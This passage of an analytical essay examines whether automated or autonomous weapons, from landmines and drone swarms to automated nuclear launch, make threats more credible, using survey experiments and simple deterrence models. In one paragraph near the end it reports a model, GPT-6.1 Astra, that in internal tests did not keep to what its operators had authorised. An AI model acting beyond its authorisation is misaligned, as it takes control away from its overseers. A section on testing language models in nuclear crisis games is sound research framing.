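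In the first survey, automation raised perceived π by 12.3 points and perceived f by slightly more, so the left side of the condition didn't grow. Respondents thought automation increased the danger to Britain by about the same amount whether or not Britain fought for Estonia. The right side of the condition shrinks a little as π rises. If X is 4, the right side falls by about three points, which would make holding back somewhat more attractive. If X is 100, it falls by about a tenth of a point, and the value of X for a nuclear attack on Britain is surely closer to 100 than to 4. So in the model, automating the threat should have made almost no difference to whether people wanted to fight.

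The same is true of the MPs. Their average answers satisfy the condition for the human threat if X is above 5.0, and for the automated threat if X is above 5.6. If anything, automation slightly weakened their reason to hold back, though neither of the underlying changes was statistically significant. These averages don't explain why fewer MPs would support crossing the line, but they could hide a relevant pattern, because the MPs who wanted to fight may be the ones who thought Putin was bluffing.

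People may not weigh the two dangers this way. Respondents who read that a computer will launch if NATO attacks may focus on that and forget that it could also launch by mistake. Or they may think the computer will stay on only as long as the standoff lasts, in which case giving up Estonia quickly would shorten the danger. The scenario didn't specify when Putin would switch it off.

Another possibility is that people want to keep well away from a trigger they don't trust. In the first survey, explicit threats also reduced support for kinds of military help that Putin hadn't forbidden. People who fear that Russia might misjudge where the line is would be expected to respond this way, but the result covers both human and automated threats, so it doesn't establish the effect of automation.

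### Why did the MPs change their minds?

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. The first is uncertainty. An MP might give the same best guess for both threats but feel less sure of it when a computer is involved, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer as they might with Putin. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because believing involves only a finite loss, while wrongly disbelieving might involve an infinite one. Backing down over Estonia would also be a finite loss, whereas nuclear war might not be.

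Being unsure of a probability doesn't by itself change the expected loss. If an MP thinks the chance of a launch is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, the average is 40%, and she should act as if she were certain it was 40%. The explanation therefore works only if she dislikes unknown odds for their own sake or concentrates on the worst case. Many people do both, so the explanation could still be right.

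The comparison with Pascal is harder to defend. His wager works because belief is supposed to avoid the infinite loss. But the MPs put the chance of an accidental launch at more than a quarter even if NATO held back. If nuclear war counts as an infinite loss, both choices risk it, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either.

The second explanation is that an automated threat gives MPs a better excuse for backing down. They could tell voters that no British government had ever faced such a machine, which sounds less weak than admitting that Putin had frightened them. This explains why MPs could become less willing to fight even though their estimate of the danger stayed the same. Compellence is hard partly because the target has to back down in public, so a threat that made this less embarrassing would be valuable. It would probably work best on politicians who already wanted a way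 out.

Schwartz and Horowitz did not directly test either explanation. They could ask the MPs only a limited number of questions, so they asked about credibility, willingness to cross the line and the risk of an accident. They didn't ask how confident the MPs were or what they would tell their constituents.

The public's answers give some support to the logic of automatic retaliation, since people thought the computer more likely than Putin to respond. The MPs' answers give it very little. Schelling's logic also gets little support, because neither group thought complying would reduce the danger enough to explain the change. An experiment could separate the motives by telling half the respondents that years of tests show the machine almost never fires by mistake. If that half were just as willing to back down as the other, fear of accidents couldn't be the reason.

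### How people judge a machine's mistakes

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) ran a similar experiment about drones. They asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone controlled by a human pilot or one whose computer program chooses the target.

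When respondents had no information about error rates, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. In a separate survey, 300 people put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and about 37% for the remote-controlled one. This 18-point gap is close to the rise in perceived accident risk that Schwartz and Horowitz found among the British public.

These beliefs were easy to change. When respondents read that data from earlier operations showed equal risks for the two drones, their odds of choosing the autonomous one roughly doubled. When they read that the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to hit civilians, the odds rose about another tenfold. A larger accuracy advantage for the autonomous drone added little. People who thought the two risks were about equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, so fear of mistakes doesn't fully explain their objection.

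Rosendorf and colleagues asked Americans about a weapon on their own side, and a wrongly aimed missile is very different from a nuclear launch. But if beliefs about automated launch systems are equally flexible, the 13-point rise in perceived accident risk may not last. A threatener could then gain by persuading its opponent that its machine rarely makes mistakes. This would lower f without lowering π, giving the opponent a better reason to stay behind the line. Putin would have trouble doing this, since British voters are unlikely to trust Russian test data.

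Specialists seem to share the public's worry. In *Emerging technology and nuclear security*, Onderco and Zutt (2021) surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers, and concluded that emerging technologies destabilise nuclear deterrence by increasing nuclear risk. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a large majority of those experts believed that technologies such as AI make unintended nuclear escalation more likely. The question was much broader than automated launch, so the answers don't give an expert estimate of f.

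Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs are the exception because politicians may have more faith in the testing a government would do before switching on such a system. That may be so, but Russia seems unlikely to test a system thoroughly in the middle of an invasion. The MPs also thought an accident fairly likely with Putin in charge, and a difference of a few points could easily go undetected in a sample of 117.

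### From a questionnaire to a crisis

Respondents answered within minutes, at no risk to themselves, and without advisers or any chance to negotiate. Nobody knows whether the results would hold over a week of a real crisis. Some features of the scenario probably weakened the threat. Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to Estonia, and Putin has made nuclear threats before without carrying them out. Other features strengthened it, including Russia's history with Perimeter and its willingness to accept enormous losses in Ukraine. Schwartz and Horowitz think these roughly cancel out and call the scenario a fair test.

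It's also unclear whether Putin was practising deterrence or compellence. NATO only had to hold back, but it had already promised to defend Estonia, so he was also trying to make it abandon a policy. Schwartz and Horowitz call the distinction partly subjective in this case and suggest varying it in a later experiment. Until someone does, the results are weak evidence about whether an automated threat could make a country withdraw from territory it already holds.

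The most important limit is that respondents were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine was real. The agencies also confirmed Putin's order in the human version, which made the comparison fair, but a real government would have much less evidence. In their later essay, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a state would be unlikely to share the source code of its launch system, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. They add that if automated threats work, states have an incentive to falsely claim to have automated their weapons.

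In the same essay they call the changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". They also claim that a mere chance that the system is real might be enough, but their surveys can't directly support this because they never varied how sure the intelligence agencies were. Doubt would presumably weaken the effect. If people thought there was only a 20% chance that the system was on, and otherwise reacted as they did to the human threat, the 12.3-point rise in perceived π would shrink proportionally to about 2.5 points.

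## Which logic autonomous weapons follow

Automatic retaliation and deliberately created risk are both ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would be ruinous for the side that made it. Most autonomous weapons aren't used to make such threats. A ship's captain would willingly shoot down a missile that was about to hit his ship, so having a computer fire for him makes the response faster but no more believable. The two methods matter only if a weapon's response could lead to something much worse for its owner, such as a general war.

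Researchers expect different things from automation. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, lists it as one of five ways a state might tie its hands, along with brinkmanship, alliance promises, tripwires and leaders who are mad or pretend to be. He argues that states nearly always refuse to tie their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. James Johnson and Kenneth Payne, who write about AI and nuclear strategy, treat automation more as a new source of chance. Michael Horowitz doubts that an opponent can infer much from it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he points out that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a weapon is.

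These views fit different weapons, so they conflict less than they seem to. Many weapons also deter by denial, meaning they make an attack fail instead of punishing it.

| System | What makes the last choice | Does the danger end if the opponent withdraws? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | The mine | Yes, except for troops already in the minefield | Denial, with a nearly certain response to a large force |
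| Ship and missile defences | A computer, in automatic mode | Usually | Denial through speed |
| Loitering munitions | A computer or an operator, depending on the setting | Only when the owner recalls them or their fuel runs out | Neither logic: an ordinary attack |
| Drone groups in a disputed zone | The software of both sides | Only if the two groups move apart | Created risk, with some denial |
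| Automated nuclear launch | A computer | Not the danger of a false alarm | Meant as a certain response, but a mixture in practice |

### Landmines

A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, and negotiation can't stop it. A lone soldier or spy crossing a minefield may miss every mine, but an invading army will almost certainly set one off. If each soldier independently has a 5% chance of setting off a mine, a company of 100 has a 99.4% chance of setting off at least one.

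The owner loses almost nothing from the explosion, so the threat is believable on its own. Its military value comes mostly from denial, because an army that has to clear a path moves slowly and is an easy target.

An army that stays out of a minefield is safe from the mines, so f is close to zero for that army. Mines kill farmers and children, often decades after a war, but these accidents do little to weaken mines as a deterrent. The model includes only the two players' payoffs, so it leaves out these deaths, which is a good reason not to judge a weapon by the model alone.

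An army already halfway across a minefield may have to pass more mines to get out, so mines suit deterrence much better than compellence. They are also easy to announce. A government can mark the edge of the field and keep the position of each mine secret. A fence with warning signs may stop people even if there are no mines behind it.

### Defences that fire by themselves

Some ships and bases have long had guns or missiles that can detect, track and shoot at incoming weapons without a human decision. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) explain that militaries allow this because a person may not have time to react to a missile or mortar shell. These defensive systems are stationary or mounted on a ship or trailer, fire mostly at objects without people in them, and repeat a few programmed actions within narrow limits. Altmann and Sauer call them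 automatic and reserve "autonomous" for weapons that will roam in open and changing surroundings, though they admit many systems fall somewhere in between.

An attacker facing such a defence worries that the attack will fail, but it may be able to reduce even a high probability of failure. Suppose the defence stops 90% of missiles and the attacker needs only one hit. A single missile has a 10% chance of getting through, but if the attacker fires twenty with the same chance each, at least one will get through 88% of the time. Altmann and Sauer note that militaries consider such saturation attacks an important way to defeat defences, whether people or computers operate them. Buying more missiles can therefore often overcome denial, though sending more bombs would not overcome Kahn's doomsday machine.

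False alarms happen. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, which Horowitz attributes to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friends from enemies. These cases aren't enough to calculate f, which also requires a count of the friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked but didn't fire on.

The opponent can see the launcher but cannot tell whether it is in automatic mode. This hardly matters, because the crew would fire at an incoming missile anyway.

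Automation matters more when a defence also shoots back at the source of the fire. Altmann and Sauer mention that some advanced automatic systems already do this. If a shell comes from across a border, perhaps because one battery commander has disobeyed his orders, such a system could shell the neighbour's territory before either government knew what had happened. This is automatic retaliation on a small scale, and the governments might then have to fight a war over it, so the owner's Y is no longer negligible.

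### Loitering munitions

A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area after launch, looks for a target and crashes into it. People choose the area, the time and the type of target for the Israeli Harpy, but the drone selects the particular radar it hits, so the last human decision comes before the target has appeared. The maker of the Altius says that an operator has to approve each attack. If so, a person makes the last decision after the target has appeared.

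A drone that hunts radars makes an enemy crew choose between switching its radar off and risking attack. If the crew switches it off, the drone has nothing to home in on, but the crew can't guide missiles at the drone owner's aircraft, which is usually the result the owner wants. This is a kind of compellence, and it can work within seconds. But the threat is small and the owner is happy to carry it out, so neither automatic retaliation nor deliberately created risk is needed to make it believable.

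Ending the danger can be harder. Altmann and Sauer point out that a drone that needs no communication link has no link for the enemy to jam or hijack, and doesn't have to wait for a distant operator to respond. But its owner can't call it back. American bomber crews under the fail-safe procedure turned around unless they received an order to attack, whereas a drone without a link attacks if it finds a target. If a government gives way at noon and the drones overhead have fuel until six, it can still lose a radar at five, and with a larger threat that delay could ruin the bargain.

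An opponent might not be able to tell which drones need human approval, even by inspecting them. Altmann and Sauer write that autonomy may be controlled by a checkbox on a screen, and that an owner could change the software back within minutes. They propose sealed recorders that would store what each weapon detected and what its operators ordered, so that inspectors could examine a suspicious attack. Such records would help establish who had made the decision, but only after the attack, and a government trying to deter one needs its opponent to know beforehand.

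### Drones over a disputed strait

Suppose two countries claim the same strait, and each sends a swarm of armed drones to patrol it. A swarm is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their movements by themselves. In 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones called Perdix, which it said made decisions collectively.

Altmann and Sauer worry about how two opposing swarms would interact in a crisis. Each has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because otherwise it may be destroyed before it can fire. One swarm's software might misclassify the glint of the sun as a rocket flame, or a drone might malfunction and swerve towards the other side. If the first swarm fires or takes evasive action, the second swarm's software may register an attack and respond, and the two could be fighting before anyone on either side had seen what was happening.

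This can happen even if neither government has built a reckless system. Each can test its own swarm thoroughly, but not against the other's real software, which is secret. Altmann and Sauer compare this to two booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon in 2011. One program set its price just below its rival's and the other set its price well above, so the prices kept rising until an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million, which neither seller had wanted. Altmann and Sauer also point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when high-speed trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the term "flash wars" for the feared military equivalent.

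Automatic circuit breakers suspended trading on the stock exchange, but two governments in a dispute have no equivalent authority above them that can suspend the fighting. On the other hand, trading programs deal with each other constantly, and their owners tolerate mistakes that an air force would not, because a bad trade costs money. The comparison is good evidence that two sensible programs can produce an absurd result together, but it is of very little use for estimating how often two swarms would do so.

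Reiter argues that inadvertent escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945, and that the major crises of the Cold War, including Cuba, were much less dangerous than most people believe. Altmann and Sauer attribute some of this record to people having time to check. Both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, from causes as trivial as sunlight on clouds or a training tape loaded by accident, and officers with ten minutes or several hours to think found the mistake. The record is therefore a poor guide to the risks of weapons that leave people no time to check.

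### Is the risk contingent?

Schelling's second game of chess models the two swarms well. The referee rolls the die only while a queen and an opposing knight are both across the centre line. Similarly, the swarms can interact only while they are close enough to detect each other. If one government takes its drones home, the danger of an accidental fight between the swarms ends.

A challenger that gives way may not take its drones home, however. Suppose the demand is that it stay out of the strait, and it complies by patrolling its own coast a few miles away. The swarms can still see each other. In an invented example, the risk that they start a general war is 6% if the challenger's drones enter the strait and 5% if they stay along the coast. Complying then reduces the risk by only one percentage point. Under the condition for deterrence that allows for false alarms, the threat works only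 if X is above 94. If both sides kept their drones further apart in normal times, so that f fell from 5% to 1%, the threat would work whenever X was above about 19, even though the risk in the strait would still be 6%. A buffer zone therefore strengthens the threat and makes peace safer.

Even with a buffer zone, either government can end the risk by withdrawing, so the risk does not determine which of them should leave. As in other forms of brinkmanship, the outcome depends on which government will bear more danger. This contest is harder to manage than most because nobody can estimate the odds. Unlike the driver with an armed hitchhiker, who can check his speedometer, a government with a swarm can't look up the chance that its software will misinterpret the enemy's. It might run a one-in-ten risk while believing it was one in a thousand.

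Swarms also create a danger unrelated to the strait. Altmann and Sauer argue that they may tempt governments into surprise attacks, because the drones are cheap, put no pilots at risk and can come from many directions at once. Small drones could kill leaders or damage the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on. A country that obeys every demand may still fear such an attack, and may prepare its own forces to fire sooner. That fear raises f and gives the country less reason to comply.

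Altmann and Sauer expect unplanned escalation of this kind only where both sides have such weapons. Against an enemy without drones, a swarm is a tool for denial or attack, and its owner creates much less of the shared risk Schelling described.

Horowitz suggests an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Governments would share information about their autonomous systems and warn each other about accidents. He notes that it is hard to convince an opponent that a software failure was an accident. The agreement would make brinkmanship somewhat less frightening, but if it reduced the accidents that happen while both sides are behaving well, more of the remaining danger would depend on what they do.

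### Turning up the autonomy

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame between forces with AI and autonomous systems. Some players used autonomy as a threat, signaling resolve and commitment by changing how much of it they gave their systems. The speed of those systems also led to unintended escalation.

Increasing the weapons' autonomy resembles putting bombers on alert. The player gives up part of the decision and makes an accident more likely, so the move combines automatic retaliation with deliberately created risk. It is a natural idea, and officers in a real crisis might well think of it too. But a wargame can show only that a course of events is possible, not how likely it is, because another group of players might have acted differently.

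The signal would also be hard to send outside a game. An opponent can see bombers disperse but can't see someone change a drone's settings. It might notice the drones reacting faster, though probably only once it was fighting them. If a government announced the change, its opponent would have to take its word for it.

RAND's researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals in a crisis, especially those meant to de-escalate. This is a serious problem for a threat that depends on compliance. A human commander who sees enemy boats turning around may guess that they are leaving. If software classifies the same movement as preparation for an attack, the opponent can comply and still be shot at.

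### Fewer lives at stake

Drones let a government fight without risking its own soldiers. Altmann and Sauer argue that this makes using force politically easier, particularly in democracies. They also argue that wargames have confirmed that governments take risks with unmanned systems that they would not take with crewed ones. More patrols and more aggressive flying would probably lead to more clashes.

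Autonomous weapons would not necessarily lead to more wars, because losing a machine rather than a crew can put less pressure on a leader to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that might have killed 150 people, saying it would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found that much harder to say if Iran had killed an American crew.

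The two effects change the risk of war in opposite directions. Suppose that crewed patrols have a 2% chance of a clash each month, and that one clash in five leads to war. The monthly risk of war is 0.4%. If drones raise the chance of a clash to 10% but only one clash in fifty leads to war, the monthly risk falls to 0.2%. If one clash in twenty leads to war instead, the risk rises to 0.5%. These numbers are made up, and nobody has reliable ones, so it is unknown whether drones raise or lower the risk of war.

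The effect of autonomous weapons on a tripwire is easier to predict. If Britain replaced its soldiers in Estonia with drones, the drones might do more damage to an invading army, but Britain could lose them all without feeling obliged to do more than replace them. Two lessons of the RAND game were that manned systems may be better for deterrence than unmanned ones, and that replacing manned systems with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Both could be true if allies judge a commitment by the equipment they can see and attackers judge it by who would die.

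Reiter would say the loss is smaller than it seems. He argues that governments don't send small forces abroad to make it hard for themselves to back down, and that opponents often doubt that the deaths of a few soldiers would bring a larger force into the war. If he is right, drones would replace a tripwire that was never very reliable.

### The officer who agrees with the machine

Keeping a person in charge of each attack doesn't guarantee that the person will make a real decision, because they may trust the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. Horowitz describes experiments in which people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

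The danger may grow as the machine improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more of these errors when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The paper also reports that American forces in the war against Iran used the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The commanders still decide, but a person making many decisions quickly has less time to question each one.

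People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a threat and shot it down. According to Lauren Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the reading.

A survey in May 2025 tested how future officers behave, using 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified targets in a military scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same experiment earlier. The cadets were less likely to misjudge the algorithm, which suggests that training helps, although the *Vincennes* crew had also been trained and still shot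 down an airliner by mistake. The survey's evidence is modest because fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and a survey of about twelve minutes can't reproduce the fear of being hit by a missile.

A person in the chain helps only if he can tell good warnings from bad ones. Suppose a machine registers 90% of real attacks and has a 15% chance of a false alarm. If an officer approves 95% of its recommendations without distinguishing between them, the chance of responding to a real attack (π) is about 86% and the chance of responding by mistake (f) is about 14%, almost the same as without him. If a second officer approves 90% of the correct recommendations but only 20% of the false ones, π falls to 81% and f to 3%. He prevents most of the accidents but also blocks a few correct responses.

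When human operators defer to an autonomous weapon's recommendations, a response can become nearly automatic even if no government has chosen to commit to one. An opponent that has heard that a human approves every attack will also underestimate how likely a response is. The result resembles Dead Hand under Soviet secrecy, because the response is as dangerous as a firm commitment but does little to deter an opponent that doesn't expect it.

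### Language models in crisis games

Computers can advise governments as well as officers, and researchers have begun to test language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in imaginary crises. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tests leading models in simulated nuclear crises and describes their reasoning as sophisticated. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates how such models tend to respond to scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

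A model can reason well and still deter badly. Its value as a threat depends on how much more often it escalates after a provocation than without one. For example, one model might choose to use nuclear weapons in 60% of games when its opponent invades and in 55% when the opponent holds back, while another does so in 20% and 1% of games. The first is more frightening, but it deters only opponents whose X is above 8, while the second deters any opponent whose X is above about 4.2. The second is the better threat because holding back lowers the opponent's risk of nuclear attack by 19 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

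Researchers could measure this by starting many games from the same position and scripting the opponent to cross the red line in half of them. Simply counting escalations would not be enough. Letting two models play freely against each other would not be enough either, because the invasion that seems to provoke one model may be a response to something that model did earlier.

The answer would apply only to the model and instructions researchers had tested. If a government replaced the model, or even just reworded its description of the crisis, π and f might both change, so a government that relied on the old figures would not know what it was threatening.

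### Automated nuclear launch

Of the five kinds of system, only automated nuclear launch directly addresses the problem of making a threat believable when carrying it out would be ruinous. It may also be the only kind that nobody has built. Reiter (2025), in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, concludes that no state has given a computer the power to carry out a commitment to go to war. He does not count Perimeter as an exception, because it left the final step to officers. He thinks states are deeply averse to giving computers this power.

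Horowitz expects some states to be less averse to automation than others. The more confident a state is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, the less reason it has to accept unreliable automation for the sake of speed. American officials have been unenthusiastic, and in 2016 the head of the command responsible for American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on board the new B-21. Russia, which considers its conventional forces weaker than America's, has shown more interest in unmanned nuclear weapons such as the underwater drone Poseidon. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted. He presents this as an argument about incentives and says there isn't enough evidence yet to test it.

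Horowitz expects states with secure nuclear forces to keep people in control. These states still have trouble making threats to retaliate against limited attacks believable, and those are the threats that automation would strengthen most. If he is right, states will be most inclined to automate where doing so adds least to the believability of their threats.

Dictators may have another motive. Horowitz points out that they often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order to launch, and a computer would remove some of the people who could refuse. But they also dislike giving up control, so they may prefer a machine that obeys them to one that acts without them. Such a machine would make a launch order more likely to be carried out, but the dictator would still have to give it.

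No government has published a figure for false alarms in an automated launch system, but history suggests how much a human check reduces the risk. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every twenty years on average, and officers recognise nine out of ten as false. The chance of an accidental launch over thirty years is then about 14%. If a computer launches on every such alarm, the chance is about 79%. Better sensors would reduce both figures.

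Horowitz thinks the most dangerous period comes when people are enthusiastic enough about a new system to install it but engineers have not yet fixed its faults. After some accidents, people may trust it less than they should. He also argues, more hopefully, that if AI detects a launch sooner, leaders have more time to check the warning. A computer that helps interpret sensor data could therefore lower f, as long as a person still decides whether to fire. Militaries also want their weapons to work, and their inability to test such systems fully is already an obstacle to adopting them.

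If a government switched on a fully automatic system, the response to a correctly detected attack might be close to certain. The opponent would still face a created risk, because while the system was on, a false alarm could lead to its destruction even if it obeyed every demand. It would also have no good way to check the machine, so it would have to guess both π and f.

According to Horowitz, the United States, Britain, France and China have all said that they will not let AI make key decisions about nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't verify these statements any better than they could verify a doomsday machine. But a government that has promised to keep a human in control can hardly tell its enemies that no human could stop its missiles.

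## Whether a state can deter by claiming that its AI is unpredictable

Promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons don't cover smaller weapons. A government could announce that its patrol drones may fire on intruders and that even the government can't be sure when they will. If an opponent believed this, the government would seem to have an easy way to make Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", with the software supplying the chance.

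Suppose two nuclear-armed countries claim the same inhabited island. One, the owner, governs it and flies armed drones over a zone that reaches twelve miles from the coast. The other, the neighbour, wants to send a patrol ship into the zone to show that it doesn't recognise the owner's rule. The owner then announces that its AI is unpredictable.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that the drones fire on the ship during an intrusion, and that one such shooting in ten leads to a general war that neither government wants. The response probability, π, is then 2%. The neighbour would lose a hundred times as much in a war as it could gain by entering unpunished (X = 100), so it should stay out if it estimates that π is above 1/101, or just under 1%. The island matters more to the owner, which would lose only thirty times as much in a war as by giving way (Y = 30). These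 figures leave out the loss of the ship itself.

The announcement deters the neighbour, at a risk worth running, only if five things are true:

1. The neighbour believes it.
2. The owner really can't restrain the drones.
3. Entering the zone puts the neighbour in more danger.
4. Withdrawing from the zone puts it in less.
5. The owner can bear the risk itself.

### What the neighbour can't predict

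The neighbour may be unsure about the owner's choices, the drones' behaviour, or whether the drones are on at all.

| What the neighbour doesn't know | How it can look for an answer | What the owner knows |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner will choose | By asking what the owner would prefer | Roughly what it intends |
| What the drones will do | From tests and past behaviour | Perhaps no more than the neighbour |
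| Whether the drones are on | By asking whether the owner would have dared | The answer |

Only the drones' behaviour is a matter of chance in Schelling's sense. Schelling thought it could make sense to keep an enemy guessing, but not about the government's own motives.

In 1957, Henry Kissinger, later Richard Nixon's national security adviser, warned that if the United States was deliberately vague about when it would fight, an enemy might conclude that it didn't intend to resist at all. History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* quotes the warning.

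Whether the drones are on depends on a choice the owner has already made, so the neighbour can ask whether a government with so much to lose would have switched on drones it couldn't control. If the neighbour thinks there is only a 40% chance that they are on, its estimate of π falls from 2% to 0.8%, and it sends the ship.

### Believing the announcement

Schelling's warning that a government can't raise a risk just by announcing it applies to the owner, who can't make harmless drones dangerous by saying that they are. An announcement is still useful if the danger already exists, because the neighbour can't be deterred by a danger it doesn't know about.

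A partial exception is that a claim can raise the risk it describes if officials act on it. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the western hemisphere with "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pointed out that this conflicted with Kennedy's own policy of keeping a response in proportion to the provocation. Yet he thought the statement itself must have made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely, because officials would probably have taken it as policy. Similarly, a speech doesn't change a drone's software, but the officers who configure the drone may loosen its rules for firing after hearing the speech.

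Schelling observed that governments have strong public-relations reasons not to tell an enemy that they are prone to disastrous errors. The owner's embarrassing admission might be more believable for that reason, since governments rarely invent faults in their own weapons. But the neighbour may also wonder why a government worried about its drones would advertise the fault instead of fixing it.

A bluff of this kind may work until somebody tests it. Kenneth Payne's 2019 essay *AI Arms and Influence*, which shares its title with his later study of language models, describes a self-driving concept car from Jaguar Land Rover with cartoon-like eyes that turn towards pedestrians. The car should always stop for someone who steps out. Payne argued that if people were certain of this, they would walk into the road whenever they liked, and that the eyes make them doubt it without good reason. Presumably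 the doubt would fade once enough people had stepped out and seen the car stop.

The neighbour could test the drones by sending in boats with nobody on board. Suppose it initially thinks the owner's claim is as likely to be true as false, and that the drones never fire if the claim is false. If the drones fire on none of ten boats, the neighbour should lower its estimate of the chance that the claim is true to about 10%. If they sink two, the neighbour has lost very little and has good reason to keep its sailors away. An owner whose claim is true should therefore welcome the test, although the result shows only how the drones behaved that day.

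### Who can turn the drones off?

Suppose the neighbour believes everything the owner has said about the software and sends its ship in anyway. The owner can now order the drones to land. If it leaves them in the air, it runs a 2% risk of a war in which it would lose 30, and it gains 1 only if the ship leaves. Leaving them up is therefore worthwhile only if the owner is more than 61% sure that the ship will leave.

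The neighbour therefore has to predict whether the person with the off switch will use it, not what the drones will do. That person faces the familiar choice between accepting the intrusion and risking ruin. However complex the software is, the owner is making an ordinary threat to leave dangerous machines running.

This ordinary threat can still work as brinkmanship, since the state that owns the AI might well accept a 2% risk of war. But claiming that nobody can predict the AI doesn't let the state avoid the usual contest over how much risk each government will bear.

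The owner could try to give up its ability to recall its drones by removing the radio link, so that each drone stays up until its fuel runs out twelve hours after launch. Suppose that an intrusion lasts for four of these shifts, each with a 0.5% chance of war. The neighbour can't avoid the 0.5% risk from the drones already in the air, but that isn't enough to keep it out. The rest of the risk depends on whether the owner is willing to launch each new shift.

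The legal doctrine of the "last clear chance" places responsibility for an accident on whoever could still have prevented it when the other party no longer could. Schelling thought that in a confrontation the advantage often goes to the side that leaves this last chance to its opponent. The owner leaves the last chance to the neighbour for at most twelve hours, then gets it back with the next launch.

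Repairs raise the same difficulty over a longer period. A government may be unable to fix a fault immediately after discovering it, but if the drones are still flying with the fault a year later, the government has chosen to keep it. Schelling thought it would be hard to stop Soviet leaders from expecting the United States to reconsider and give them what his children called "one more chance". The neighbour would expect the owner to reconsider too, especially if a software update could fix the fault.

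OpenAI's handling of one of its models supports that expectation. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests didn't reliably keep to what its operators had authorised. A company losing sales and a government defending an island have different reasons to hold back. Still, the obvious response to a system that exceeds its authority is to withdraw it, and the neighbour may expect the owner to do that before sunset.

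### "The AI did it"

A state may find unpredictable software more useful as an excuse than as a threat. Schelling compared low-level intrusion to a driver slowly nudging the car that blocks his way and cracking a few lights. If the driver makes it look accidental, or can blame an impetuous chauffeur, he may not lose face when the other car doesn't move.

If a drone sinks the neighbour's ship, the owner could likewise express regret and blame the software. The neighbour's leaders could then tell their public that nobody had attacked on purpose, which would make it easier not to retaliate.

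But the risk of war was supposed to keep the neighbour out. If the excuse cuts the chance that a shooting leads to war from one in ten to one in fifty, π falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the neighbour has too little reason to stay away. The neighbour also learns nothing from an accidental shot about how hard the owner would fight for the island. It might still avoid the zone to protect its ships, but then it is deterred by the threat of losing ships rather than the risk of war, and a predictable drone would work just as well.

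The owner also can't easily use the same fault as both a warning and an excuse. If it has announced that the drones may fire on intruders, it can't plausibly call the first shooting a surprise. If it has announced nothing, the excuse is more believable, but the neighbour had no warning to deter it. And if the owner blames a malfunction and then launches the same drones the next morning, the neighbour will have good reason to treat a second shooting as deliberate.

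Governments have begun to arrange ways of explaining such accidents to each other. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. If the owner and the neighbour had such a channel, the owner could use it to disown stray shots outside the zone but not shots at intruders. The neighbour would then be safer staying out, and entering would be as dangerous as before. Apologising for every shot would weaken the owner's threat.

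### Does entering make the neighbour less safe?

Saying "We can't be sure when the drones will fire" helps the owner if it means that an intruder may or may not come under fire, but not if it means that the drones may fire on anybody.

With π at 2% and X at 100, the condition that allows for false alarms is met only if f, the risk of war if the neighbour stays out, is below about 1%. Suppose there is a 12% chance that, during the same period, the drones mistake one of the neighbour's ships outside the zone for an intruder and fire on it. If one shooting in ten leads to war, f is 1.2%, and the neighbour does better by sending its ship in, even though a ship inside the zone is much more likely to come under fire.

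The owner's real position could be worse, because an unprovoked attack on a ship in open water may cause more anger than an attack on an intruder. If one in five such attacks leads to war, even a 6% chance of an attack outside the zone gives the same f of 1.2%.

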